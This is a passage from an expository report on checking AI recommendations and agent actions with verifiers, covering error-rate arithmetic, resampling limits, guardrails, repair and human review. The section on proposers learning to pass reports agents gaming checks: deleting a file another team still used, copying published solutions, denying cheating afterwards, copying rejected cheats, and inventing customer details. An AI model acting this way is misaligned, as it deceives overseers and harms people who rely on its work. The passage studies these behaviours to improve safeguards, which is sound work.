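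Others in the discussion questioned Omohundro's step from physics to engineering. Calculating how water freezes under pressure requires observations of real water as well as the fundamental laws, and engineers rely on approximations that they have tested only in familiar conditions. Rules for safe bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could probably satisfy the rules and exploit what they leave out, a form of the optimizer's curse in which an adversary does the search.

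They also discussed the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore. One participant noted that power sources on a circuit diagram never fail, so a proof based on the diagram would not account for a loss of power. Omohundro accepted that proofs cannot prevent physical failures in general. He said the aim is to limit their probability, the damage they do and an attacker's ability to cause them.

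In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that guaranteed safe AI has only moved the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Given that, he would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen. He maintains a widely used testing tool and supports formal verification as one method among several, but thinks some papers claim too much for it.

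Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They answer the charge that the world is too complex to model in three ways:

- The model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor.
- An AI system that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate models are possible.
- Every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a model makes them explicit.

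The second answer does not help with ordinary harm, because a language model can recommend an overdose without an accurate model of anything. The third is the best reply to Hatfield-Dodds, because moving the problem is worthwhile if it becomes easier to inspect. A pharmacologist can examine the concentration equation in a minute and test it with a blood sample, but cannot do the same with the billions of parameters behind the 1,000 mg recommendation. In diplomacy, the problem moves to a model that nobody can test, so Hatfield-Dodds's criticism holds in full.

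In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous external concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. Young proposes physical limits that work whatever the software does. For example, an infusion pump could be built so that it cannot deliver more than a fixed amount per hour. Setting that limit still requires a model of outcomes, because someone has to decide what amount is safe.

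### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas discussed in this report is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs first.

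In November 2025 the programme dropped a major part of that plan. ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for building models and proofs, but it cancelled the selection and broadened its work on tools that any AI system could use. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose no applicant.

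In the thesis published in May 2026, Ammann, the new director, put the amount moved to tools at £18 million. Ammann also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Work on applications starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier American programme had shown that verified software on real machines, including a manned helicopter, could withstand sustained attacks by expert teams.

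ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and to politics, so the change is not evidence that modelling the physical world failed. But models of outcomes are also easiest to obtain at the new starting point, because a program is already a formal description of what it will do. ARIA plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

Ammann's thesis also acknowledges much of what Hatfield-Dodds said. As AI systems take over finding proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit. ARIA is therefore funding tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and that compare a model's predictions with what happens once a system is in use.

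## How errors in the verifier limit what can be trusted

Retrieval checks, translated policies and models of outcomes all accept some bad recommendations. The probability that an accepted recommendation is good depends on the verifier's error rates and on how often the proposer is right.

### How many accepted recommendations are good

Let p be the proposer's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are good. Let t be the verifier's true-accept rate and f its false-accept rate. Out of all recommendations, a share pt is good and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is bad and passes anyway. Therefore

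share of accepted recommendations that are good = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to 1,000 recommendations and a verifier that accepts 95% of good ones and 10% of bad ones.

| Proposer's accuracy | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Share of accepted that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 | 10 | 98.8% |
| 70% | 665 | 30 | 95.7% |
| 30% | 285 | 70 | 80.3% |
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 51.4% |

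The verifier is the same in every row. On routine cases, where the proposer is usually right, nearly every recommendation that passes is good. People need the check most on hard cases, but when the proposer is right only one time in ten, a recommendation that passes is only slightly more likely to be good than bad.

*Odds Law* (2026) writes the same result in terms of odds, the number of good recommendations for every bad one:

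odds after acceptance = odds before × t/f

If a verifier accepts 95% of good recommendations (t = 0.95) and 10% of bad ones (f = 0.1), t/f is 9.5. When only 10% of the model's recommendations are good, the odds that one is good are 1 to 9 before checking and about 1 to 1 after the verifier accepts it. For 95% of accepted recommendations to be good, the odds must reach 19 to 1, so t/f would have to be 171. With t still at 0.95, the verifier could accept only about one bad recommendation in 180.

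Real verifiers may do even worse on hard cases, because t and f can change as well as p. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 language models checked one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The models accepted right answers less often as the problems got harder, but how often they rejected wrong answers followed no clear pattern. If t fell from 0.95 to 0.70 in the 10% case, the share of accepted recommendations that are good would drop from 51.4% to 43.8%.

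### Trying again until something passes

A rejected recommendation costs little if the proposer can simply produce another. Suppose each attempt is an independent draw with the same p, t and f, and the loop stops at the first acceptance. Each attempt passes with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f. After at most N attempts,

chance of ending with a good recommendation = (pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The last factor is the chance that anything passes. It approaches 1 as N grows, but pt/s, the share from the first formula, does not change.

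In the 10% case, a single attempt produces a good recommendation 9.5% of the time, a bad one 9% of the time, and otherwise nothing. Allowing up to ten attempts raises these figures to 45% and 42%. The loop then produces an answer far more often, but nearly half of its answers are still bad.

Attempts in a real loop are not independent if the verifier explains its rejections. A useful explanation can raise p, as it did when the plan validator VAL pointed out GPT-4's errors, but an explanation can also show the proposer how to pass the check without fixing the problem.

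The share of good answers can fall with more attempts if cases differ in difficulty, because easy cases pass early and later attempts go mostly to hard ones.

### Resampling computer code

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, presented at ICLR 2026). They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, each with a few tests. They used these original tests as the verifier, and counted a solution as correct only if it also passed the many additional tests in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They generated at least 200 solutions per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

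One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones.

For each model, the researchers calculated what share of the solutions that passed the tests were correct. This share is the highest accuracy that unlimited resampling could achieve, and it was lower for weaker models. For many of them, it was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would let them match it. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

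They also published a simple model of the process for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and the model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results for the attempt on which a solution first passes:

| Attempt | Tasks that end here with a correct solution | Tasks that end here with a wrong solution | Share correct |
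|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38% |

If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. If the harm is ten times as large, it's better not to ask the model at all.

The measurements are consistent with this. When a wrong solution was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. The models are old and the tasks are simple, so current models would have higher ceilings on these tests. But the arithmetic implies a ceiling for any verifier that accepts some wrong answers.

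Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of passing solutions that are wrong, which depends on p as well as f. A higher rate for weak models therefore doesn't mean that their wrong solutions are more likely to pass. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used the HumanEval data from Stroebl and colleagues to calculate f itself, the share of wrong solutions that pass, and it rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

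Both findings can be true. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and all correct solutions pass. If incorrect solutions pass at these rates, about 88% of the weak model's passing solutions are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but each one is more likely to pass. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with language models as verifiers.

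### Making the verifier stricter

Many verifiers return a score, so their users must choose a threshold for acceptance. Raising the threshold lowers both t and f. Suppose a strict threshold accepts 60% of good recommendations and 1% of bad ones. In the 10% case, the share of accepted recommendations that are good rises from 51.4% to 87%, and the average number of attempts before something passes, 1/s, rises from 5.4 to 14.5. More computation therefore improves accuracy if it is used to make the extra attempts that a stricter threshold requires.

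Plotting t against f for every possible threshold gives the verifier's *ROC curve*. In *ROC-n-reroll* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Dorner, Chen and colleagues prove that for any one question, the accuracy of resampling depends only on p and this curve. As the threshold rises towards its maximum, t and f usually both shrink to zero, and what matters is the ratio between them. If t/f approaches a number m, then

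highest achievable accuracy = mp / (mp + 1 − p)

In the example, t/f at the strict threshold is 60. If a stricter threshold accepts 6% of good recommendations and 0.1% of bad ones, the ratio is still 60 and the accuracy is still 87%, but the loop takes 145 attempts on average.

Verifier errors impose the same limit on generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The limit disappears only if some score threshold accepts a few correct answers and no incorrect ones. The verifier is then sound at that threshold, though far from complete, and a system can get a correct answer by generating answers until one passes.

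Early gains in accuracy are a poor guide to how high accuracy can eventually go, because they come from discarding obviously bad answers, while the limit depends on how well the verifier separates good from bad among the answers it scores highest. Dorner and colleagues had a small model answer school mathematics questions and used two models, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, to score the answers. With few attempts per question, accuracy was the same with either verifier, but with many attempts it was higher with the larger one. A trial with only a few attempts per question would have missed this difference.

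### Search guided by an imperfect verifier

A verifier can also guide the proposer before it finishes a solution. In *beam search*, a language model writes several versions of the next step, a verifier scores the partial solutions, and the search continues only from the best ones. If the verifier discards every partial solution that could have led to the right answer, the search can no longer reach it. This risk grows with each step, as prediction errors do in look-ahead search.

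In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions without guidance. They used two models with seven billion parameters and counted a problem as solved if at least one of the final solutions was right.

Guided search was ahead with a single final solution, by more than 20 percentage points in one comparison. With 32 solutions, it was behind in every setting, by about 5 to 10 points on school mathematics and 20 to 30 points on competition problems. The team examined failed searches that used one type of verifier and found that 77% to 89% had discarded a promising partial solution.

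The gap was also larger on harder problems. With 32 solutions and that type of verifier, guided search trailed by 3 points on the easiest competition problems and 24 points on the hardest. When the training data excluded the hardest level, guided search trailed by 33 points on that level.

The comparison makes repeated sampling look better than it is, because someone still has to find the right answer among the 32, and a poor verifier may fail at that too. But if a sound verifier, such as a proof checker, can check complete answers, it is safer to generate many of them without using the imperfect verifier in the earlier steps.

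### What a second verifier adds

Suppose a second verifier has the same rates as the first, 95% and 10%, and a recommendation passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, the pair accepts 0.95² = 90.25% of good recommendations and 0.10² = 1% of bad ones. In the 10% case,

share good = (0.1 × 0.9025) / (0.1 × 0.9025 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 90.9%

If the two verifiers always make the same errors, adding the second leaves the share at 51.4%. Language models fall between this case and fully independent errors, because they often learn the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli measured among nine models, the share would be about 69%.

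Requiring both to accept also rejects more good recommendations, almost 10% instead of 5% if the errors are independent. A majority vote avoids this, but Iyengar shows that it lowers the achievable accuracy whenever it multiplies false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts. With eight language models judging answers to competition mathematics problems, a vote of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers by a smaller factor, from 93.1% to 95.5%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting mostly repeated their shared mistakes.

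On graduate-level science questions, the same kind of vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Without labelled examples, nobody could have known beforehand whether the vote would help or hurt.

A second verifier of a different kind, such as a program that applies the label's limit, is less likely to share a language model's mistakes.

### When the proposer learns to pass

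The false-accept rate depends on both the verifier and which bad recommendations it receives. Suppose a program reads the first number before "mg" and compares it with the 400 mg daily cap. It rejects "1,000 mg a day" but wrongly accepts "400 mg, three times a day", which is 1,200 mg.

If only 2% of bad recommendations have this form and the program catches all others, f is 2%. With a proposer that is 70% accurate, 99.1% of what passes is good. Suppose the hospital then trains the proposer to get its recommendations accepted, or lets it retry with the reasons for each rejection. The three-times-a-day wording passes the verifier, so it becomes more common, even if the model has no intention to deceive. If it reaches 60% of bad recommendations, f rises to 60% and only 78.7% of what passes is good, although the verifier hasn't changed.

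Dorner and colleagues prove that if training rewards a model only for passing a check, and nothing else constrains the model, its answers to a question end up distributed like the answers that resampling would have accepted. In the 10% case, the trained model would be right 51.4% of the time, a large improvement. But all its answers would pass the check, so running it again before acting would not catch any of the wrong ones. The verifier that approves a recommendation should therefore differ from any verifier used to train the proposer.

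Recent tests show that this kind of gaming is common, though its frequency varies widely by model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. As of December 2026, the rates range from under 1% of runs to over 60%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these tests, in which an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. A verifier that measured only free space would have accepted the result.

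Telling a model not to cheat helps only partly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models security exercises, and some looked up published solutions instead of solving the problem. Strict instructions made cheating much rarer overall but made four models cheat more. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated is also unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the models that cheated in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute did not admit it.

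Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with teams of agents that could see one another's submissions. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A system with several proposers should therefore keep rejected cheats out of the record those proposers share.

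The rates show that a value of f measured on a cooperative proposer may not last. They do not give f for any particular verifier, because researchers design such tests to tempt the models. *Maestro Order* (2026) describes a system that keeps estimating both error rates while in use. If a verifier's t/f drifts towards 1, the system gives that verifier less weight and adds checks that the proposer has not encountered. It also favours checks that carry out a specification over checks that judge whether an answer looks plausible, because the false-accept rate of specification checks does not depend on how the proposer arrived at the answer. A proposer can still exploit whatever the specification leaves out.

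### Measuring a verifier before use

To estimate t and f, people need recommendations from the actual proposer, with a reliable label for each. The labels can come from experts or from a slower, more thorough check, such as the extended tests used for code. The verifier then judges the same recommendations without seeing the labels.

The precision of f depends on the number of bad recommendations in the sample. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, 1,000 recommendations contain only about 50 bad ones, so evaluators usually need to collect failures deliberately, for example from past incidents or from cases that experts know to be hard.

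A verifier that accepts none of the bad recommendations in a test may still have a substantial false-accept rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false accepts in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The table shows what such a perfect test result guarantees if t is 95%.

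| Bad recommendations tested, none accepted | Upper bound on f | Share good at 70% accuracy, at least | Share good at 10% accuracy, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95.9% | 52.6% |
| 100 | 3% | 98.7% | 77.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 99.6% | 91.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99.9% | 97.2% |

If a test contains only 30 bad recommendations, a verifier that rejects them all could still be hardly better than the one at the start of this section, which accepts 10% of bad recommendations. Errors in the labels limit what larger tests can show. If experts wrongly mark one bad recommendation in 100 as good, the test cannot establish that f is below about 1%.

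A verifier's average error rate can hide a high error rate on hard cases. Suppose a verifier accepts 9 of 450 bad recommendations on easy cases and 15 of 50 on hard cases. Its overall false-accept rate is 4.8%. At that rate, 69% of accepted recommendations would be good when the proposer is right 10% of the time. But the proposer has that accuracy on the hard cases, where the false-accept rate is 30%, so the true share is 26%. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) separately measures how well verifiers tell right answers from wrong ones on problems that the proposer solves less than 20% of the time, which can reveal this weakness.

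An average true-accept rate can mislead in the same way. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check agents' work. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected everything on their task. An average t of 70% could therefore mean that the loop works well on most tasks and can never succeed on the others.

These measurements apply only to the proposer they were made with. Iyengar compared how 19 scoring models treated wrong answers from a small and a large version of Llama 3.1. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller one's. The difference disappeared when the threshold was set separately for each version so that 90% of right answers passed. A hospital that upgrades its language model should therefore measure its verifier again and may need a new threshold, even if the new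 model is more accurate. Tests that only pass or fail an answer have no threshold to adjust, so the only way to reduce a higher false-accept rate is to add better tests.

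## What to do when a recommendation fails the check

Rejecting a dose of 1,000 mg a day prevents an overdose, but the patient still needs treatment. The system can stop after rejecting the dose, correct the dose itself, ask the language model for another recommendation, or pass the case to a person. Similarly, guardrails for agents that send email or move money block an action, rewrite it or escalate it, according to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026).

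| Response | In the drug example | When it is safe | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Order nothing | Leaving things as they are does little harm | The patient goes untreated |
| Repair automatically | Change 1,000 mg to 400 mg | Every permitted correction serves the original purpose | The new dose obeys the rule but does not help |
| Ask again with the reason | Tell the model that the limit is 400 mg | Attempts are few, and each new answer goes through the full check | The model finds an answer that passes without being right |
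| Defer | Send the case to a pharmacist | A qualified person can decide in time | The delay does harm, or the person approves the mistake |

### Rejecting

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) covers a case where rejecting a command does little harm. Before an agent runs a command on a computer, a program checks whether the command exists, has valid syntax and uses real options. If the program rejects a valid command, the agent can write another one, but a command that silently does the wrong thing may be impossible to undo.

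A badly written rule can leave an agent with no way to proceed after a rejection. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn written company policies into rules that block an agent's actions. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. Simple automatic tests for such defects repaired or removed 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. When the team replayed rules over recordings of an agent that had worked without them, one rule would have blocked 95.9% of the calls it governed in successful runs.

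Correct rules can block legitimate work too. In a banking test, a rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. Attacks had succeeded 46.5% of the time before the rule was added, and the rule stopped every payment to an attacker's account. But it also blocked payment of a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, but with only 16 tasks, that drop could be due to chance.

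A broader ban prevents agents from completing more legitimate tasks. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that let agents read customers' records but never change anything. The success rate of direct attacks, where the harmful instruction is in the request itself, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. The success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them required a change.

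### Repairing

Automatic repair is safest when it changes only how a recommendation is written, for example from 0.35 g to 350 mg. Lowering a dose from 1,000 mg to 400 mg is riskier. The label permits the new dose, but nobody has judged whether it would work for the patient or whether another drug would be better.

LEANGUARD checks agents' actions against a policy written in the proof language Lean. When it rejects an action, a program tries a limited set of changes. It returns a changed action only if the change preserves what the user wanted and Lean can prove that the policy allows the result. Suppose an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend another 70. The program can reduce the 70 to 40, but only if the task allows a smaller amount.

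Sankar and colleagues tested automatic repair on recorded rejections from simulated customer service. In 252 cases the problem was an editable value, and the program found a provably permitted edit for 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these edits sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the repairs, so the test does not show how many tasks they would have rescued. There is some indirect evidence that they could help, because the agent later made the same correction itself in 22 of the 88 cases, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with seven of the other 66.

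A repaired action still has to pass the normal check, since the situation may have changed. In LEANGUARD, a customer's confirmation covers one exact action and can be used only once, so approval of the original action does not apply to the edited one.

### Asking again

Telling the proposer why its recommendation was rejected helps only if the proposer can act on the reason. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that identified the broken rule and gave a hint, using five models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. With the hint, agents later carried out 9.1% of rejected actions properly, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal, and they repeated fewer forbidden requests. The overall task success rate was 70.9% with hints and 68.9% with bare refusals, a difference that could be due to chance.

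*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found a larger benefit from checks that give a reason when they reject an action. On 50 simulated airline tasks, four short rule programs raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test. Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from a rule about cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked an action. Another rule was right only 5% of the time. A wrong rejection with a clear explanation can lead the model away from a correct plan, so each rule should be measured separately.

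*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, Agent-C, which uses a constraint solver to test each action while the model is still writing it. If the action breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model rewrite only the faulty part. With Agent-C, a small model completed 42.1% of shop tasks, compared with 36.5% when the system sent back an error message and asked again. Rewriting only the faulty part requires the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Commercial providers do not supply these, so with their models Agent-C has to ask again.

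The system should limit the number of attempts, because each one gives a bad answer another chance to pass an imperfect check. If they all fail, the case should go to a person.

### The verifier tax

Blocking bad actions does not ensure that the agent finishes its task properly. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Verifier Tax* with τ-bench, a test in which language models serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three setups: alone, with a planning step and a general verifier, and with a planning step and a verifier given the company's safety rules. Each model ran 165 tasks three times in each setup, for a total of 2,970 runs. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions.

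The main measure is the *safe success rate*. For run i, let Rᵢ be 1 if the task ended with the correct result and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent broke any safety rule along the way. Over n runs,

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

A refund for the right amount therefore counts as a failure if the agent never confirmed who the customer was.

For GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, the verifier blocked 94.1% of the actions that broke the rules, but the safe success rate (SSR) was below 5% in almost every setting. Dantas and colleagues call this gap the verifier tax. SSR was just as low without a verifier, so the original results do not support their summary that "enforcement reduces SSR". The table shows these results beside those of Kamath and colleagues on the same benchmark.

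| Study and model | Tasks | Safe success without a verifier | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Shop | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Sah and colleagues, GLM-4-9B | Airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| | Shop | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Kamath and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | Airline | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| | Shop | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 42.0% | 43.5% |
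| | Shop | 76.5% | 80.5% |

The two studies used different safety rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But the verifier did not lower the safe success rate in either study, and it doubled the rate with Qwen3-32B. Sah and colleagues call the extra computation a tax. Their agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with planning and verification as without.

The low rates in their study have a more specific cause. GPT-OSS-20B invented customer or order details in 93.7% of its shop runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the task counted as a success. The verifier was instructed always to approve tools that search for a customer, so it was unlikely to stop such a lookup. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any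 identifier that did not come from an earlier search.

The system also had a weak last resort, which was to carry out the agent's latest proposal after three rejections in a row. This happened in only 28 runs, and in each of them the verifier had returned the same reason all three times, so further attempts would probably not have helped.

Dantas and colleagues give the verifier tax their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one unreplicated study of one benchmark. The models tested were also small, and another small language model simulated the customers. Some of the recovery rates are based on very few cases. For example, the finding that GPT-OSS-20B never recovered from a safety rejection on the shop tasks rests on three cases.

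### When to act without review

Let p be the probability that a recommendation is right, given everything the checks have found. Suppose a wrong action costs L, a review costs D, and the reviewer always finds the mistake. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, while a review always costs D. Acting at once is better if

(1 − p)L < D

which is the same as

p > 1 − D/L

If a wrong dose counts as a loss of 1,000 and a review as a loss of 10, the system should act without review only when a recommendation is more than 99% likely to be correct. The verifier in the previous section accepted 95% of good recommendations and 10% of bad ones, which raised accuracy from 90% for all the proposer's recommendations to 98.8% for the accepted ones. This is still below 99%, so a pharmacist should review the accepted recommendations.

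Real reviewers miss some mistakes. If they catch a share r and never spoil a correct recommendation, a review saves only r(1 − p)L, and the threshold becomes

p > 1 − D/(rL)

If r is 70%, the threshold falls to 98.6%, and the system could act on the same recommendations. Review is less worthwhile when the reviewer is less reliable, but acting is no safer than before. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system needs a better reviewer or verifier.

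### When doing nothing does harm

D includes the harm caused by waiting. If a patient needs a drug within the hour and a specialist will take three hours, D might be 300 instead of 10, which lowers the threshold from 99% to 70%. Rejecting the recommendation without a review can also harm the patient. If leaving the patient untreated means a loss of 500 and a wrong treatment means a total loss of 1,000, treatment is better when p is above 50%. Sometimes the doctor can safely act on part of the recommendation, for example by starting with a dose that the label allows and having a specialist review the rest of the plan.

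Emergency triage, the decision about who needs care immediately, shows how much these consequences matter. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that gives medical advice. In written test cases, the service recognised only 48% of clear emergencies and unnecessarily sent about 10% of the other patients to an emergency department. It told some patients with life-threatening conditions to see a doctor within a day or two.

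Yamin and colleagues gave several models the same 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate request, for a recommendation. Comparing the two answers shows how each model trades off missed emergencies against false alarms.

Suppose missing an emergency costs k times as much as an unnecessary referral, and let q be the probability of an emergency. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of qk, and a referral has an expected cost of 1 − q. Referral is therefore better if

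q > 1/(1 + k)

The model should refer patients whose probability of an emergency is above 50% when k is 1, or above about 9% when k is 10.

All the models recognised urgency well. Their chance of rating a random emergency as more urgent than a random non-emergency ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. Their decisions varied more. With no instructions about costs, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of emergencies but sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to hospital.

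Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but less far than the instructions required, and some small models without a reasoning step barely changed. A hospital that specifies how to weigh these errors therefore has to test whether its model follows the instructions.

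The trade-off between missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals does not fully explain why ChatGPT Health missed emergencies. It caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. The version in the original study is no longer available, so nobody can test its instructions and safeguards directly.

The same trade-off applies when a verifier cannot settle a case. LEANGUARD blocks an action if information is missing or unreadable. The rule programs that Reddy and colleagues tested let the action through if the program crashes, to avoid blocking legitimate work. The better default depends on whether a wrong action or a delay would do more harm.

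### A system that defers

Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, built a system that decides which cases a person should see. A specially trained language model, much smaller than a chatbot, reads clinical notes in English, Hindi or Punjabi and assigns each to one of six categories, such as spinal or hip disorders. Fixed rules then defer the case if any of these conditions holds:

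- **Low confidence:** The model's probability for its chosen category is below a threshold.
- **Missing evidence:** The symptoms in the note do not support the category, or contradict it.
- **Language risk:** A separate screen finds a high risk of a language-related error.

The team tested the rules on 5,000 past records.

| | Accept everything | Defer doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases accepted automatically (coverage) | 100% | 72.3% |
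| Accuracy on accepted cases | 71.5% | 84.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 1,425 | about 564 |
| Cases sent to a person | 0 | about 1,385 |

The rules chose the cases fairly well, since about 62% of the deferred answers were wrong, compared with 16% of the accepted ones. But reviewers would have had to read about 524 notes the model had classified correctly, and they would never have seen 564 errors. By the formula above, automatic acceptance at 84.4% accuracy makes sense only if a review costs more than about 16% of what an error costs. That may be true for sorting notes into a queue, but not for choosing an operation.

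The absolute figures may be unreliable. The same model was right on 87.9% of cases in the full test set but only 71.5% in the sample of 5,000, and a random sample of that size should have given almost the same result as the full set.

No clinician reviewed the deferred cases. Ali and colleagues illustrate the effect of review by assuming that reviewers correct 70% of the errors sent to them, or about 603 of 861. About 822 wrong answers would then remain among the 5,000, more than two thirds of them in accepted cases that no person saw. Removing those errors would require a stricter rule for acceptance, which would send reviewers more cases.

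### Whether reviewers catch the mistake

A human reviewer is also a verifier, with a false-accept rate and a true-accept rate. In the outpatient prescription test described earlier, two junior pharmacists accepted a third of the system's false alarms. Where false alarms are common, reviewers become more likely to dismiss correct ones, as prescribers do when they dismiss hospital alerts by habit.

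*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. A label such as "verified" could strengthen this bias enough to cancel the benefit of the check. Suppose a careful doctor with no verifier catches 95% of 300 bad recommendations, so 15 get through. A verifier that blocks 90% of the 300 would leave 30, all marked "verified". If the label reassured the doctor so much that they caught only 40% of these, 18 would get through, more than without the verifier.

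In general, let f be the verifier's false-accept rate, r₀ the share of bad recommendations that the reviewer catches without the verifier, and r₁ the share that they catch among those with the label. Adding the verifier lets more bad recommendations through if

f(1 − r₁) > 1 − r₀

This is unlikely with a careless reviewer, who has little vigilance to lose. If r₀ is 50%, a verifier with an f of 10% reduces errors even if the doctor approves every labeled recommendation. The risk is greatest with reviewers who were already good.

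An exact label, such as "Within the drug label's dose limit for an eGFR of 25, measured on Tuesday; other medicines not checked", shows the doctor what still needs to be examined, whereas "Verified" suggests that the whole recommendation is right. The doctor could also write down a dose before seeing the model's, then look more closely if the two differ.

A hospital can measure r₁ by adding known mistakes to a simulated review queue, with the same labels and workload as the real one, and counting how many the reviewers catch. The formula for acting without review should use this measured value instead of the assumption that a person will notice.
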